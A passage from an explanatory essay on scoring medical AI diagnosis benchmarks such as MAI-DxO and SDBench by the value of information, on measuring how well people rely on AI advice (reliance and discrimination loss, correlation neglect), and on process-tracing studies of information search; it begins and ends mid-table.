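| o3 alone | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| MAI-DxO with o3, on a budget | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| MAI-DxO with o3, no budget | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| Several MAI-DxO panels combined | 85.5% | $7,184 |

The physicians had a median of 12 years' experience, and the best got only 41% of cases right. But all were generalists, 17 of them in primary care, and in practice they would have referred many of these patients to specialists. In the study, they couldn't consult colleagues, search engines, reference sites or AI, partly because the original articles are online. The researchers also asked them to complete as many cases as possible, which may have encouraged them to stop early. The physicians averaged under 12 minutes per case.

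The comparison with o3 has a different weakness. o3's instructions told it to ask for enough information to reach a diagnosis and didn't mention cost. Some of the panel's savings may therefore come simply from telling a model that cost matters. The panel's gain in accuracy over o3, from 78.6% to 81.9%, was not statistically significant, although the gains for most other models were.

### The October 2026 study

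A later version of this research appeared in *Science* on October 22, 2026, and added a set of more typical emergency cases. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) gives the main results.

| Cases (2026) | MAI-DxO | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
| 304 complex journal cases | 83% | 36% with textbooks and online references, 22% without |
| Emergency cases | 80% | 47% |

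A version designed to save money got 81% of the complex cases right, at less than half the estimated cost of the systems Microsoft compared it with.

Giving physicians references answers one of the main criticisms of the 2025 comparison. The references seem to have helped them considerably, but they remained far behind the system. The physicians still worked alone, and Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026) describes them as general physicians, so nobody yet knows how the system compares with a hospital team. The 2026 study was a separate evaluation and included newer models such as GPT-5, so the drop from 85.5% to 83% doesn't mean that MAI-DxO got worse.

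The emergency cases matter because the journal cases are so unusual. Nori and colleagues acknowledge that none of the patients in their 2025 study was healthy or had a harmless complaint, so they couldn't measure false alarms. This limitation is more serious when estimating value of information, because a test for a rare disease is worth much more among patients chosen for their rare diseases. A system tuned on such cases could learn to order tests that would be worthless in an ordinary clinic, just as the gauge is worthless at a flood risk of 1%.

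Nori, Daswani and colleagues write in *SDBench*, the page that accompanies the *Science* article, that the newer cases come from hospital records and resemble discharge summaries. Clinicians usually know the diagnosis when they write those summaries, so the cases may contain the kind of hindsight that Zhu and colleagues studied in other clinical benchmarks. Any such hindsight remains when the text is released piece by piece.

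Microsoft plans to test MAI-DxO with patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, where researchers will compare its assessments with those of physicians.

### What a diagnosis and a bill leave out

If systems are scored only on diagnostic accuracy and cost, two that reach the same correct diagnosis and each spend $3,000 get identical scores. This is true even if one ordered a single scan that could have ruled out two dangerous diseases, while the other ordered six tests that could not have changed anything and then guessed correctly.

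The benchmark also penalizes every test that finds nothing, even when ordering it was sensible, so if two systems reach the same diagnosis, the one that skipped such a test scores higher. This averages out to some extent over many cases, because skipping tests will sometimes lead to a wrong diagnosis, but the average won't show which requests were mistakes.

Low testing costs can also be misleading, because a model can achieve them by leaving out necessary tests. *Language-Specific Differences in Large Language Model Diagnostic Reasoning* (2026), which compared models in English and Polish, avoided this problem by calculating costs only for plausible diagnoses where the model's proposed examinations had earned a perfect score.

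A correct diagnosis also does not necessarily mean that the tests improved treatment. 字母榜's *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026), a Chinese news article on the *Science* study, describes a patient with weak legs, bruises, bleeding gums and missing teeth. GPT-5 alone focused on nerve disorders, ordered a series of tests and never found the cause. MAI-DxO identified scurvy as a possible cause because the patient had had a gastric bypass and ate little fruit, then confirmed it with a vitamin C test.

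Suspecting scurvy was the valuable step, because vitamin C is cheap and generally safe, and a doctor could have started giving it before the test result came back. The test may have been worth its price mainly because it ended the search for other causes. On the benchmark, the system gets credit for the correct diagnosis whether or not the test would have affected the patient's care.

### Do models ask and stop well?

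Many medical evaluations can't show whether a model would order the right tests, because the evaluators decide what the model sees. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026) describes another *Science* study, in which researchers graded an OpenAI model's diagnoses at three points between a patient's arrival in the emergency department and admission to hospital. This tests how well the model diagnoses from partial information, but not whether it would have looked for the right information next.

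In the 2025 Microsoft study, weaker models tended to stop too soon. They considered few diseases and so never ordered the tests that would have revealed the others. The strongest models tended to continue too long, and o3 on its own spent more than twice as much per case as the physicians. Nori and colleagues read through its cases and found that it ordered tests that were reasonable for the diseases it was considering, but not the ones that would have reduced uncertainty most per dollar.

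Arya Rao and colleagues found that models were good at naming the final diagnosis but worse at listing the possible ones (reported in HealthDay's *large language models perform poorly for differential diagnosis*, 2026). That weakness matters for ordering tests, because a model can't choose a test to distinguish between two diseases if it has identified only one. M3 Global Research's summary of recent work also reports that models settled on a diagnosis too early when several were possible. Rao and colleagues scored diagnostic testing as one of five skills, but their headline index combines all five, so a model could score well on it while choosing tests badly.

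*ER-REASON*, a benchmark built from emergency department notes, measures the narrower skill of judging how a new finding should change a doctor's beliefs. Two emergency physicians wrote questions on this skill using 194 patient encounters. A model needs the skill to work out how useful a medical test would be, but it could answer such questions perfectly and still order the wrong test.

### Scoring each request

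An evaluator can score requests directly by calculating what each was worth at the time. Suppose a patient has a 10% chance of a disease that does 100 units of harm if untreated. Treatment prevents the harm, but its price and side effects total 20 units. These numbers match the flood example. The doctor can make any of these requests, priced in the same units.

| Request | Positive if the patient has the disease | Positive if not | Value | Price | Net value |
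|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question about symptoms | 60% | 20% | 1.2 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| Blood test | 80% | 10% | 4.6 | 1.0 | 3.6 |
| Scan | 95% | 5% | 6.7 | 4.0 | 2.7 |
| Biopsy | 100% | 0% | 8.0 | 9.0 | −1.0 |

The blood test is the best first step, although it is less accurate than the scan or the biopsy. The evaluator can score each request, regardless of the test's result, by how far its net value falls short of the best available. The scan falls 0.9 short and the biopsy 4.6. Stopping without any test has a net value of zero, so it falls 3.6 short.

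The value of a test changes after each result. If the blood test is positive, the chance of disease rises to 47%, and a scan is worth 8.2, provided that its errors are unrelated to those of the blood test. This is well above the scan's price of 4, so the doctor should order it. If the blood test is negative, the scan is worth only 0.9, and the doctor should stop testing. An evaluator can therefore mark down a doctor for skipping the scan after a positive result or ordering it after a negative one.

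Choosing tests by whether their results could change treatment is a different rule from stopping once a diagnosis is certain enough, as MAI-DxO does. Suppose a patient has a 60% chance of one infection and a 40% chance of another, and the same drug cures both. A test that distinguishes them removes a lot of uncertainty but doesn't affect treatment. Another patient has a headache that is 95% likely to be harmless and 5% likely to be a treatable bleed in the brain. This diagnosis is much less uncertain (an entropy of 0.29 bits, against 0.97 for the infection), yet a scan could save the patient's life. A system that always ordered the test that reduced uncertainty most would choose the infection test over the scan.

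Scoring each test request separately can undervalue tests that are useful only in combination. One positive X-ray could not justify treating the woman in Baron and Hershey's case, but two positive X-rays with unrelated errors would raise her chance of cancer to 46%, well above the threshold for treatment. The first X-ray would look useless if no other test followed, but a plan to take a second if the first is positive might be worthwhile. Evaluators should compare whole plans where they can, though the number of possible plans grows quickly with the number of tests.

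The calculation needs the probability of each disease given what the doctor knows, the chance of each test result for each disease, and a payoff for each treatment of each disease. Ten diseases and five treatments require 50 payoffs, plus ten probabilities for every yes-or-no test. Researchers built diagnostic systems on these principles from the 1960s onwards, but Nori and colleagues say the systems didn't spread because detailed probabilities were hard to get from experts.

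Language models can now provide such estimates with little effort. As with luck correction in poker, though, wrong odds would produce scores that look precise but are wrong. A partial check is to have the system estimate the probability of each test result before receiving it, then grade those forecasts with the Brier score. This requires real test results, because with results generated by the Gatekeeper, the check would measure only how well one model predicts another.

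An evaluator could also score each test request twice, once with the system's own probabilities and once with independent ones. If a request makes sense only with the system's probabilities, the system chose sensibly but its probabilities were wrong. If it doesn't make sense even with those, better medical knowledge alone won't fix the problem.

### When people disagree about payoffs

The value of a test depends on how good or bad the outcomes it could lead to are, and people can reasonably disagree about that. An insurer and a patient may disagree about how bad a month of pain is, and two patients may disagree about how bad a drug's side effects are. Some people want a diagnosis even if it won't change their treatment, because they have plans to make or relatives who might have inherited the disease. A calculation that counts only a test's effect on treatment would wrongly value their tests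 at zero.

Leaving payoffs out of an evaluation doesn't avoid the dispute over them. In the 2025 results, moving from the budget version of MAI-DxO to the combined panels costs $4,788 more per case and yields 5.6 more correct diagnoses per 100 cases, or about $85,500 for each additional correct diagnosis. Whether this is a good use of money depends on what a correct diagnosis does for the patient, which accuracy and cost don't measure.

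A better response is to repeat the calculation over a range of payoffs. In the example of the four requests, keep the cost of treatment at 20 and vary the harm from the untreated disease. The blood test is then worth ordering for any harm between 55 and 780, so someone who puts the harm at 70 and someone who puts it at 500 should both prefer it to no test. The choice between the blood test and the scan is more sensitive to the harm, because the scan becomes the better single test once the harm exceeds 160. An evaluator could fairly mark a doctor down for ordering nothing, but should report that the choice between the two tests depends on the payoffs.

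Evaluators should agree on the range in advance with the people it affects, because a wide enough range could make almost any request look justified. They should also vary the probabilities. With the harm at 100, the blood test is worth its price if the initial chance of disease is between about 4.5% and 50%. Evaluators should vary the harm and the chance of disease together as well, because two values that are each within their range can combine to make the test worthless. With a harm of 60 and a 5% chance of disease, for example, even a positive result wouldn't justify treatment.

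## Separating good use of AI advice from agreement with it

An AI's recommendation is also a piece of information, and a doctor who receives one must decide how much it should change the diagnosis. "Appropriate reliance" is usually defined as accepting the AI's advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong, so a score based on this definition depends partly on luck. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of ways to measure reliance, still uses a similar definition. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) uses a similar scheme, in which someone who abandons a correct first answer for wrong advice has over-relied on the AI.

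### Marking people on what they could not know

Suppose a doctor and an AI disagree on 100 yes-or-no diagnoses, so exactly one of them is right each time. In 50 cases the patient has a long medical record, and the AI is right in 45 of them. In the other 50 the record is short, and the AI is right in 15. The doctor can see how long the record is, but nothing else that separates the AI's correct answers from its mistakes.

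The best policy is to follow the AI on long records and overrule it on short ones. This gets 45 + 35 = 80 cases right, and no other use of the available information can be expected to do better. Yet under the usual definition, a doctor who follows this policy over-relies on the AI five times and under-relies on it 15 times. All 20 "errors" are bad luck, like the flood that comes at a 10% risk. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) argues more generally that a definition of appropriate reliance has to allow for how little the decision-maker knew at the time.

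The usual definition can also suggest the wrong remedy. Suppose that in another clinic the AI is right in 80 of 100 disagreements, and the doctor can't see anything that distinguishes those cases from the other 20. A doctor who follows the AI in 90 of the 100, picked at random, will on average accept 18 wrong recommendations and reject eight right ones, and so decide 74 cases correctly. This doctor relies on the AI too little, because following it every time would get 80 right. Yet most of the doctor's mistakes look like over-reliance, which suggests following the AI less often.

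Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, point to a contradiction in published experiments. People working with an AI often did worse than the AI alone, which suggests they followed it too rarely, but most of their mistakes came from accepting wrong advice.

Counting how often people follow the AI is no better. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2024), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, describe an AI that is right in seven of ten cases and a person who follows it in seven. If the person rejects exactly the three wrong recommendations, all ten decisions are right. If the person accepts those three and rejects three correct ones instead, only four decisions are right.

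### Two kinds of loss

Guo and colleagues instead compare people with an ideal decision-maker who sees the case, the person's own first answer and the AI's answer, and then picks whichever answer is more likely to pay off. They start with the reliance level, which is how often a person follows the AI when the two disagree:

γ = Pr(final answer = AI's answer | AI's answer ≠ person's first answer)

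The rational baseline, *R*₀, is the better of two fixed policies, always following the AI or always keeping one's own answer:

*R*₀ = max(E[payoff of person's answer], E[payoff of AI's answer])

In the medical example these policies score 60 and 40, so the baseline is 60. The rational benchmark, *R*, is what the ideal decision-maker would score by choosing case by case, given the visible information *v*:

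*R* = E[max(E[payoff of person's answer | *v*], E[payoff of AI's answer | *v*])]

Here that is 80. The most that anyone could gain by combining the two sets of answers is 20, the gap between the benchmark and the baseline.

A real person who scores *B* may fall short of the benchmark by following the AI too often or too rarely, or by following it in the wrong cases. To separate these, Guo and colleagues calculate *R*ₘ, the best score the ideal decision-maker could get if forced to follow the AI exactly as often as the person did. They rank the disagreements by how much better the AI's answer is expected to be, and accept it from the top of the list down until they reach the person's reliance level. Then

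reliance loss = (*R* − *R*ₘ)/(*R* − *R*₀)

discrimination loss = (*R*ₘ − *B*)/(*R* − *R*₀)

The table applies these formulas to four doctors.

| Doctor's policy | Reliance level | Score (*B*) | Best score at that level (*R*ₘ) | Reliance loss | Discrimination loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always follow the AI | 100% | 60 | 60 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Follow it half the time, at random | 50% | 50 | 80 | 0 | 1.5 |
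| Follow it 80% of the time, at random | 80% | 56 | 68 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Follow it on long records only | 50% | 80 | 80 | 0 | 0 |

The doctor who follows the AI at random half the time has the right reliance level but the worst score of the four. In a study that recorded only how often people followed the AI, this doctor would appear to use it perfectly. The total loss of 1.5 is above 1 because the doctor did worse than the baseline, which requires no judgement about individual cases.

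The doctor who always follows the AI has a discrimination loss of zero only because this doctor never chooses between cases, so a zero loss isn't always a sign of skill. A high reliance loss also doesn't mean that following the AI less often would help. If that doctor followed the AI in only half the cases, without knowing which half to choose, the score would fall from 60 to 50. Guo and colleagues accept that steps to reduce one loss will probably affect the other.

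The formulas use payoffs, so they work even when some mistakes are worse than others. Payoffs also show whether a departure from the "ideal" reliance level matters. If the AI and the person are both guessing, every reliance level does equally badly, so even a large departure does not lower the expected payoff.

### Fake reviews, law-school questions and re-arrests

Guo and colleagues applied these measures to three published experiments. In one, Lai and Tan asked people to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. Five groups saw the AI's verdict. Some of these groups also saw highlighted words or example reviews, and one saw a statement of the AI's accuracy. Lai and Tan reported that people did better and accepted more of the verdicts when they received more information from the AI.

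In the reanalysis, the AI alone would have outscored the people it was advising in every group. The rational benchmark was barely higher than the AI's score, so people's first answers contained almost nothing useful that the AI lacked. Guo and colleagues conclude that the task was poorly suited to studying whether people and AI do better together.

A gap this small makes the two losses hard to interpret, because both formulas divide by it. If the benchmark in the medical example were 61 instead of 80, the doctor who scored 50 would have a total loss of 11. Evaluators should therefore also report the raw scores.

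People who saw highlighted words and people who were told the AI's accuracy had similar reliance losses, but those told the accuracy had a lower discrimination loss. This is surprising, since a single accuracy figure can't show which verdicts are wrong. Knowing the accuracy may have helped people judge how sure they needed to be of their own answer before overruling the AI.

Bansal and colleagues used questions from the LSAT, the US law-school admission test, with an AI about as accurate as the participants. People with the AI did better than either people or the AI alone. Explanations of the AI's answers made no significant difference overall, but they raised scores when the AI was right and lowered them when it was wrong. Bansal and colleagues therefore suspected that explanations made people rely on the AI too much.

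People followed the AI more often than the ideal decision-maker would have, but this barely lowered their scores. When Guo and colleagues forced the ideal decision-maker to follow the AI as often as people did, its score hardly changed. People's main loss came from following the AI on the wrong questions. Advising them to trust the AI less would hardly have helped unless they also learned which of its answers to doubt. They had achieved only a small part of the possible improvement from baseline to benchmark, so there was a lot left to gain. Guo and colleagues suggest that explanations should show when the AI tends to be right, not just how it reached its answer.

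In the third experiment, by Fogliato and colleagues, participants read a defendant's profile and predicted whether the person would be re-arrested. One group saw the AI's assessment together with the profile. The other group made a prediction first, then saw the assessment and could revise their answer. Accuracy did not clearly differ between the groups.

According to the reanalysis, people who answered first had a lower reliance loss and a slightly higher discrimination loss. Their baseline was also a little lower, so the same raw performance meant they made better use of what was available. Answering first seems to help people follow the AI about as often as they should, but it doesn't seem to help them pick the right cases in which to follow it.

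Participants also estimated the probability of re-arrest. With the AI's help, they gave better probability estimates than unaided people did, but their yes-or-no predictions were only as good. An evaluation that collected only yes-or-no predictions would not have detected the improvement.

### What a signal adds to a person's decisions

A high discrimination loss shows that people followed the AI in the wrong cases, but not what they overlooked. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-Making*, developed a measure that can help to find it. They reason that any information a person used should show up in how that person's decisions vary from case to case. An ideal decision-maker first sees only those decisions, *D*, and then also sees a further signal, *V*, such as the AI's prediction or a detail of the case. The signal's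 complementary information value is the rise in expected payoff:

complementary value of *V* = *R*(*D* and *V*) − *R*(*D*)

This is the value of information again, but measured on top of whatever the decisions already contain.

In the medical example, suppose the ideal decision-maker sees both original answers and the doctor's final decision. If the doctor always follows the AI, the final decisions provide no information about the length of the records, so adding the length raises the score from 60 to 80. If the doctor follows the AI only on long records, the ideal decision-maker can already infer the length from the decisions, so adding it doesn't raise the score.

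Record length also has no complementary value if the doctor uses it backwards and follows the AI only on short records. That doctor gets just 20 cases right, but the ideal decision-maker can still work out the length of each record from the decisions. A low complementary value therefore shows that someone's decisions contain the information, not that the person used it well.

Guo and colleagues applied the measure to radiologists' reports and five AI models on 12,229 chest X-rays, using blood tests to establish which patients had heart problems. Each model added at least 20% of all the available information value to what the reports contained, and the reports added something to each model. VisionTransformer added the most at every decision threshold, so doctors should prefer it to the other models however they weigh missed cases against false alarms. But the comparison is probably unfair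 to the radiologists, because software had reduced each written report to "positive", "negative" or "uncertain".

The measure also shows how much of the information in a good prediction people fail to use in their decisions. In an experiment by Groh and colleagues, 5,524 people judged whether videos were deepfakes, first alone and then with an AI's estimate. The AI's predictions contained about 65% of the available information value, and people's judgements alone contained about 15%. After people saw the AI's estimate, their judgements contained only 30%.

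*Unexploited Information Value in Human-AI Collaboration* (Guo, Hartline and colleagues, 2024), an earlier analysis of the same data, found that of seven features researchers had labelled in the videos, a flickering face was the one the AI used best and people used worst. Seeing the AI's estimate improved people's use of this feature only slightly.

People's judgements reflected whether a video showed someone with dark skin more than the AI's judgements did. The measure counts this as useful information because it was related to which videos in the set were fake. An evaluator may have good reasons not to want people to use it.

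To test whether an AI with more complementary value helps people more, Guo and colleagues asked 421 people to guess the prices of 12 houses each, first alone and then with one of two AIs. Both AIs had average errors of about 14%. One used two details that participants saw only as "Feature X" and "Feature Y", with disguised values, so its predictions contained information that people could hardly use themselves. Its complementary value was 4.6 percentage points of error, compared with 2.0 for the other AI.

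Some participants saw no explanation, and some saw a standard one showing how far each detail had moved the predicted price. Others saw the standard explanation with highlights on the details where the AI had information that people usually lacked. The table shows how much the average error fell when people could use the AI.

| Explanation | AI with extra information | AI without it |
|---|---|---|
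| None | 5.96 points | 6.33 points |
| Standard | 5.88 points | 6.22 points |
| Standard with highlights | 6.94 points | 5.31 points |
| All groups together | 6.24 points | 5.96 points |

Overall, the difference between the AIs could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.555). The AI with more to add was clearly more helpful only when highlights showed people where to look. Even this result is less certain than it appears, because the significance tests treat each person's 12 guesses as if they came from 12 different people.

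Complementary value was also an imperfect guide to how much people improved in older data on four other tasks. Judging art and detecting sarcasm ranked first and second on both measures, but the other two tasks swapped places. Complementary value measures the possible gain, which people may not achieve.

### Counting the same evidence twice

People may fall short partly because they treat the AI's opinion as independent of their own when both rest on the same evidence. Economists call this correlation neglect. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how much independence matters. A disease affects one person in a thousand, and a doctor and an AI each flag 70% of sick patients and 1% of healthy ones. A single flag raises the chance of disease to only 6.5%. If the doctor and the AI use unrelated evidence, two flags raise it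 to 83.1%.

Now suppose the AI reads the same X-ray in the same way as the doctor, so they always agree. The AI's flag adds no information, and the chance of disease is still 6.5%. A doctor who takes the agreement as independent confirmation will believe the chance is 83.1%, and may start a dangerous treatment on a patient who is probably healthy.

Amin and colleagues analysed this problem in a theoretical model. They treat what the doctor and the AI know as two collections of clues, and define the overlap, λ, as the share of the AI's clues that the doctor already has. Precision is 1 divided by the variance of an estimate's error. Let τ₀ be the precision of background knowledge, τ_H that of the doctor's clues and τ_A that of the AI's. Without the AI, the doctor's expected squared error is 1/(τ₀ + τ_H). With the AI, a doctor who ignores the overlap has an expected squared error of

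1/*T* + 2λτ_A/*T*², where *T* = τ₀ + τ_H + τ_A

If a weak AI has a precision τ_A of 0.5, τ₀ and τ_H are both 1, and the doctor already has 75% of the AI's clues, using the AI raises the expected error from 0.50 to 0.52. An ideal user would lower it to 0.49. In this model, the AI always helps if the overlap λ is below one half. With more overlap, it does harm until τ_A exceeds (τ₀ + τ_H)(2λ − 1), which is 1 in this example.

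*AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) adds a second behaviour to the model, the weight people give the AI. It links misplaced trust to reliance loss, and neglect of overlap to discrimination loss. But discrimination loss can also have other causes. For example, a doctor who follows the AI at random has a large discrimination loss without counting anything twice.

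Their model also gives a reason not to push everyone towards full trust. For someone who ignores overlap and trusts the AI fully, a weak AI can do harm once the overlap passes 50%. For someone who gives it half the weight, the threshold is 75%. People who appear to under-rely on an AI may therefore be protecting themselves, perhaps by accident, against double-counting.

Kong and colleagues tested the model on ChatBench, a study in which online workers answered questions on mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. The workers answered first alone and then with GPT-4o or a small Llama model, both now old. Kong and colleagues analysed 2,199 pairs of answers, in which accuracy rose from 61.2% alone to 82.4% with the AI. But workers gave the AI only about a quarter of the weight an ideal decision-maker would have.

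The results rule out workers ignoring overlap completely, but they can't show how well workers allowed for it, because there was too little overlap to matter much. It was an estimated 7% for GPT-4o and 13% for Llama. Mathematics had the most, at about 20%, and moral reasoning had almost none. A good test would need a task where people and the AI rely heavily on the same evidence, as radiologists and image models do.

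*Learning from an Unknown DGP* (Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid, 2026) describes such a study, by Agarwal and colleagues. In the model that best fitted their estimates, the radiologists neglected the overlap and gave the AI too little weight.

Kovach and colleagues found a different pattern. They asked 377 people to judge from photographs whether strangers were over 21, before and after seeing an AI's opinion. People who treated the AI's agreement as independent confirmation should have become more certain. But those who already put the chance that a stranger was over 21 above about 62% hardly changed their estimates, on average, when the AI also said "over 21". They may have sensed that the AI was judging the same photograph, or they may have ignored useful evidence.

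### What the ideal decision-maker knows

All these comparisons depend on how the analyst constructs the ideal decision-maker. The analyst has to estimate how likely each answer was to be right, given everything the decision-maker could see. If every case has its own text, no two cases are alike, so there is only one result for each. An analyst who estimates the probabilities directly from those single results creates an ideal decision-maker who knows every answer in advance.

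In the medical example, this would raise the benchmark from 80 to 100. The analyst would again be judging people by hindsight, because the doctor who made perfect use of the records would have a reliance loss and a discrimination loss of 0.25 each just for not knowing the results.

Guo and colleagues treat this overfitted figure as an upper limit on the true benchmark and base their main results for the three experiments on it. To get a lower limit, they group similar cases, estimate the odds within each group and check the estimates on data they had set aside. They report that their conclusions also hold with this method.

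The LSAT is still an awkward case, because the text of each question determines its answer. An ideal decision-maker who could use the whole text would never be wrong, while one who saw only the type of question might barely beat the baseline. The size of the discrimination loss therefore depends on how much of the text the analyst lets the ideal decision-maker use.

A crude benchmark can score lower than real people. Kong and colleagues simulated a rule that chose between the worker's answer and the AI's using only the worker's stated confidence and how often the AI got that question right in repeated attempts. With GPT-4o, the rule followed the AI in 92% of disagreements, compared with 70% for the workers, and raised accuracy from 85.1% to 87.7%, still slightly below the AI's own 88.4%. With Llama, the rule did 1.4 points worse than the workers. Kong and colleagues suggest that the workers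 could read the AI's reasoning and judge whether it made sense, which the rule could not do.

The ideal decision-maker also knows odds that participants may never have had a chance to learn. Suppose the doctor knows that the AI is right in 60 of the 100 disagreements but doesn't know that the length of the record matters. The doctor's best policy is then to follow the AI every time, yet the formulas give a reliance loss of 1. That loss measures what better information would be worth, but it isn't evidence of poor judgement. In most of the studies that Hullman, Kale and Hartline reviewed, participants similarly couldn't have identified the best choice.

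Evaluators can deal with this by calculating a second benchmark for someone who knows only what the participants knew, which would be 60 here. They can also tell participants the odds, though that may not change much. Kovach and colleagues gave about half of their participants the AI's accuracy and its error rates for people over and under 21. Participants responded in broadly the same ways with and without this information.

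People also have to state their own judgement before they see the AI's, because otherwise nobody can tell whether a person who agrees with the AI was following it. As Schoeffer and colleagues point out, many real decisions don't begin with an independent judgement, and asking for one may anchor people to their first guess. The re-arrest experiment suggests that asking for a judgement first can change how well people rely on the AI, which is the behaviour under study. Evaluators also need the correct answer to each case, but institutions may record outcomes badly or not at all.

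The formulas also assume that people end up with either their own first answer or the AI's. On an LSAT question with four options, the AI's reasoning might lead someone to a third answer. People guessing a house price will often settle somewhere between their own figure and the AI's.

### How clinicians use advice

Clinicians use AI in ways that these measures can miss. In *Under what influence*, Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues analysed more than 15,000 decisions by 330 clinicians in four diagnostic studies. Clinicians and the AI agreed in up to 81% of cases, but the AI's effect on decision quality varied widely between studies. The researchers argue that neither agreement nor the rate at which people switch to the AI's answer is enough to judge a system. This criticism applies directly to the reliance level, which is a switching rate, and less to the two losses, which measure how much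 worse the switching made decisions.

Campagner and colleagues prefer to measure influence, which includes changes in a clinician's confidence or perception as well as in the final decision. Suppose a doctor suspects a harmless cyst and the AI agrees. Because they agree, the case doesn't count towards the reliance level. But the doctor may now feel sure enough to cancel a follow-up scan, and that could matter more to the patient than many of the cases that do count.

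Evaluators can capture some of the effect of advice by asking for a probability before and after it and grading both with a proper scoring rule. If a doctor moves from 70% to 95% because the AI agreed, the scores will show over many cases whether the extra confidence was justified. Campagner and colleagues link the AI's influence to how often the final decisions were correct, so their approach reintroduces some of the luck that Guo and colleagues tried to remove.

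Probabilities still don't show how the advice helped. Experienced diagnosticians rely on habits they can't fully describe, such as where they look first on an image and when they zoom in. A radiologist might reject the AI's diagnosis but notice a small fracture because the AI had marked that part of the scan. Measured by reliance level, this would count as ignoring the AI.

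## Tracking how people gather information before they choose

To find out how the radiologist noticed the fracture, an evaluator could record where the radiologist looked. Psychologists use the term process tracing for recording what people look at, ask for or say on the way to a choice. It can reveal a careful search that ended badly or a careless one that ended well by luck, provided the evaluator has some standard for a good search.

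### Mouselab and the 15-second limit

In *Adaptive Strategy Selection in Decision Making*, Payne, Bettman and Johnson (1986) used a program called Mouselab that hides each piece of information in a box on the screen. A box opens when the cursor enters it and closes when the cursor leaves. The program records which boxes people open, in what order and for how long.

In one experiment, 16 students made 40 choices, each between four gambles. The gambles in each choice shared the same four possible outcomes and probabilities, but differed in what each outcome paid. This information filled 20 boxes, four for the probabilities and 16 for the payoffs. Half of the choices had a 15-second limit.

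| Average per choice | No limit | 15 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Boxes opened, counting repeats | 35.0 | 16.7 |
| Time on each box | 0.67 s | 0.49 s |
| Share of time on the most likely outcome | 37% | 40% |
| Order of search (+1 = one gamble at a time, −1 = one outcome at a time) | −0.22 | −0.28 |

Someone who works out what each gamble is worth moves between the payoffs of one gamble, while someone who asks which gamble pays best on the most likely outcome moves between gambles. The measure in the last row subtracts the number of moves between gambles from the number within a gamble, then divides by the total.

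Under time pressure, the students worked faster, concentrated on the most likely outcome and more often compared the gambles one outcome at a time, though this last change was of borderline significance (*p* = 0.059). They also spread their time less evenly across the outcomes, but no less evenly across the gambles. When ten other students had 25 seconds, they sped up but didn't change their order of search. Payne and colleagues suggest that people first work faster, then become more selective, and change strategy only if that isn't enough. This is plausible, but it rests on two small groups of students.

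Opening fewer boxes may have been sensible when time was short. Payne and colleagues also simulated ten strategies, scoring accuracy on a scale where 0 is choosing at random. One strategy weighed every payoff by its probability, which is the best method when time is unlimited. In one set of problems, its accuracy fell from 1.0 to 0.2 under the tightest time limit. Another strategy started with the most likely outcome, discarded every gamble that paid too little on it, and then moved to the next most likely. Its average accuracy fell only from 0.69 to 0.56. An evaluator who marked people down for each unopened box would often have preferred the worse strategy.

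### A spider's web with hidden rewards

To judge a search, an evaluator has to know which information was worth looking up. In *Leveraging artificial intelligence to improve people’s planning strategies*, Callaway, Jain and colleagues (2022) calculated this for a planning game and built a tutor that taught people to search better.

Players moved a spider from the centre of a web to one of its corners in three steps, collecting a reward or paying a penalty at each stop. The amounts were at most 4 at the first stop and 8 at the second, but 24 or 48 at the third. All the amounts were hidden, but before the first move players could uncover any of them for $1 each in game money. A good player looks at the last stop first because it matters much more than the others.

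The tutor used an optimisation method, not a language model. It treats the search itself as a series of decisions. Let *b* be what the player knows so far and *c* the next step, which is either a click or a decision to stop and move. The value of a step is

*Q*(*b*, *c*) = E[*r* + max over *c*′ of *Q*(*b*′, *c*′)]

Here *r* is the immediate payoff, *b*′ is what the player will know afterwards, and *c*′ is the step after that. The payoff *r* is −1 for a click and, for stopping, the expected reward of the best route given what the player knows. After stopping, there is no next step. The program starts from situations with nothing left to uncover and works backwards.

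Suppose, for example, that a smaller web has only two corners and no other rewards, and each corner is equally likely to hold +48, +24, −24 or −48. A player who moves without uncovering a corner scores 0 on average. The table shows what to do after uncovering one corner.

| First corner | Best next step | Expected payoff from there |
|---|---|---|
| +48 | Go there | 48 |
| +24 | Uncover the other corner | 29 |
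| −24 | Uncover the other corner | 5 |
| −48 | Go to the other corner without looking | 0 |

After +24, for example, there is a one-in-four chance that the other corner holds 48, an improvement of 24, so looking there is worth 6, or 5 after the fee. The four results average 20.5, which makes the first click worth 19.5 after the fee. It would be worth 17 if the player could make only one click, so the chance to make a second adds 2.5.

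This applies the value of information to every click. As with requests for medical tests, the size of a mistake is how far the chosen step falls short of the best one available. In the small web, moving without looking loses 19.5, and uncovering the second corner after finding +48 loses 1.

For the full web, Callaway and colleagues found that the best strategy starts by checking the corners. A player who finds a +48 there should go straight to it without checking the rewards along the way. If no corner is better than all the others, the player should work backwards towards the centre until one route is ahead.

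### Feedback on the search or on the move

In the first experiment, 151 people played 10 practice rounds and then 20 test rounds without feedback. During practice, one group received feedback on every click and the decision to stop. After a mistake, they waited at least two seconds, and longer for worse mistakes, while the tutor highlighted the locations they should have uncovered or told them they should have stopped looking. A second group received similar delays and messages about the direction of their first move, and a third practised without feedback.

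The second group's feedback used all the rewards in the web, including those the player hadn't uncovered. Someone who found a +48 and sensibly went straight there could still get a penalty because a hidden route was worth more. Because this feedback used hindsight, it is a good comparison with learning from results, but nobody tested feedback on whether the move was best given what the player had seen.

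The table shows the average test scores in five experiments. A score of 0 corresponds to choosing a route at random, and 100 corresponds to the best strategy, or an approximation to it in the larger tasks.

| Test | Feedback on search | Feedback on moves | No feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
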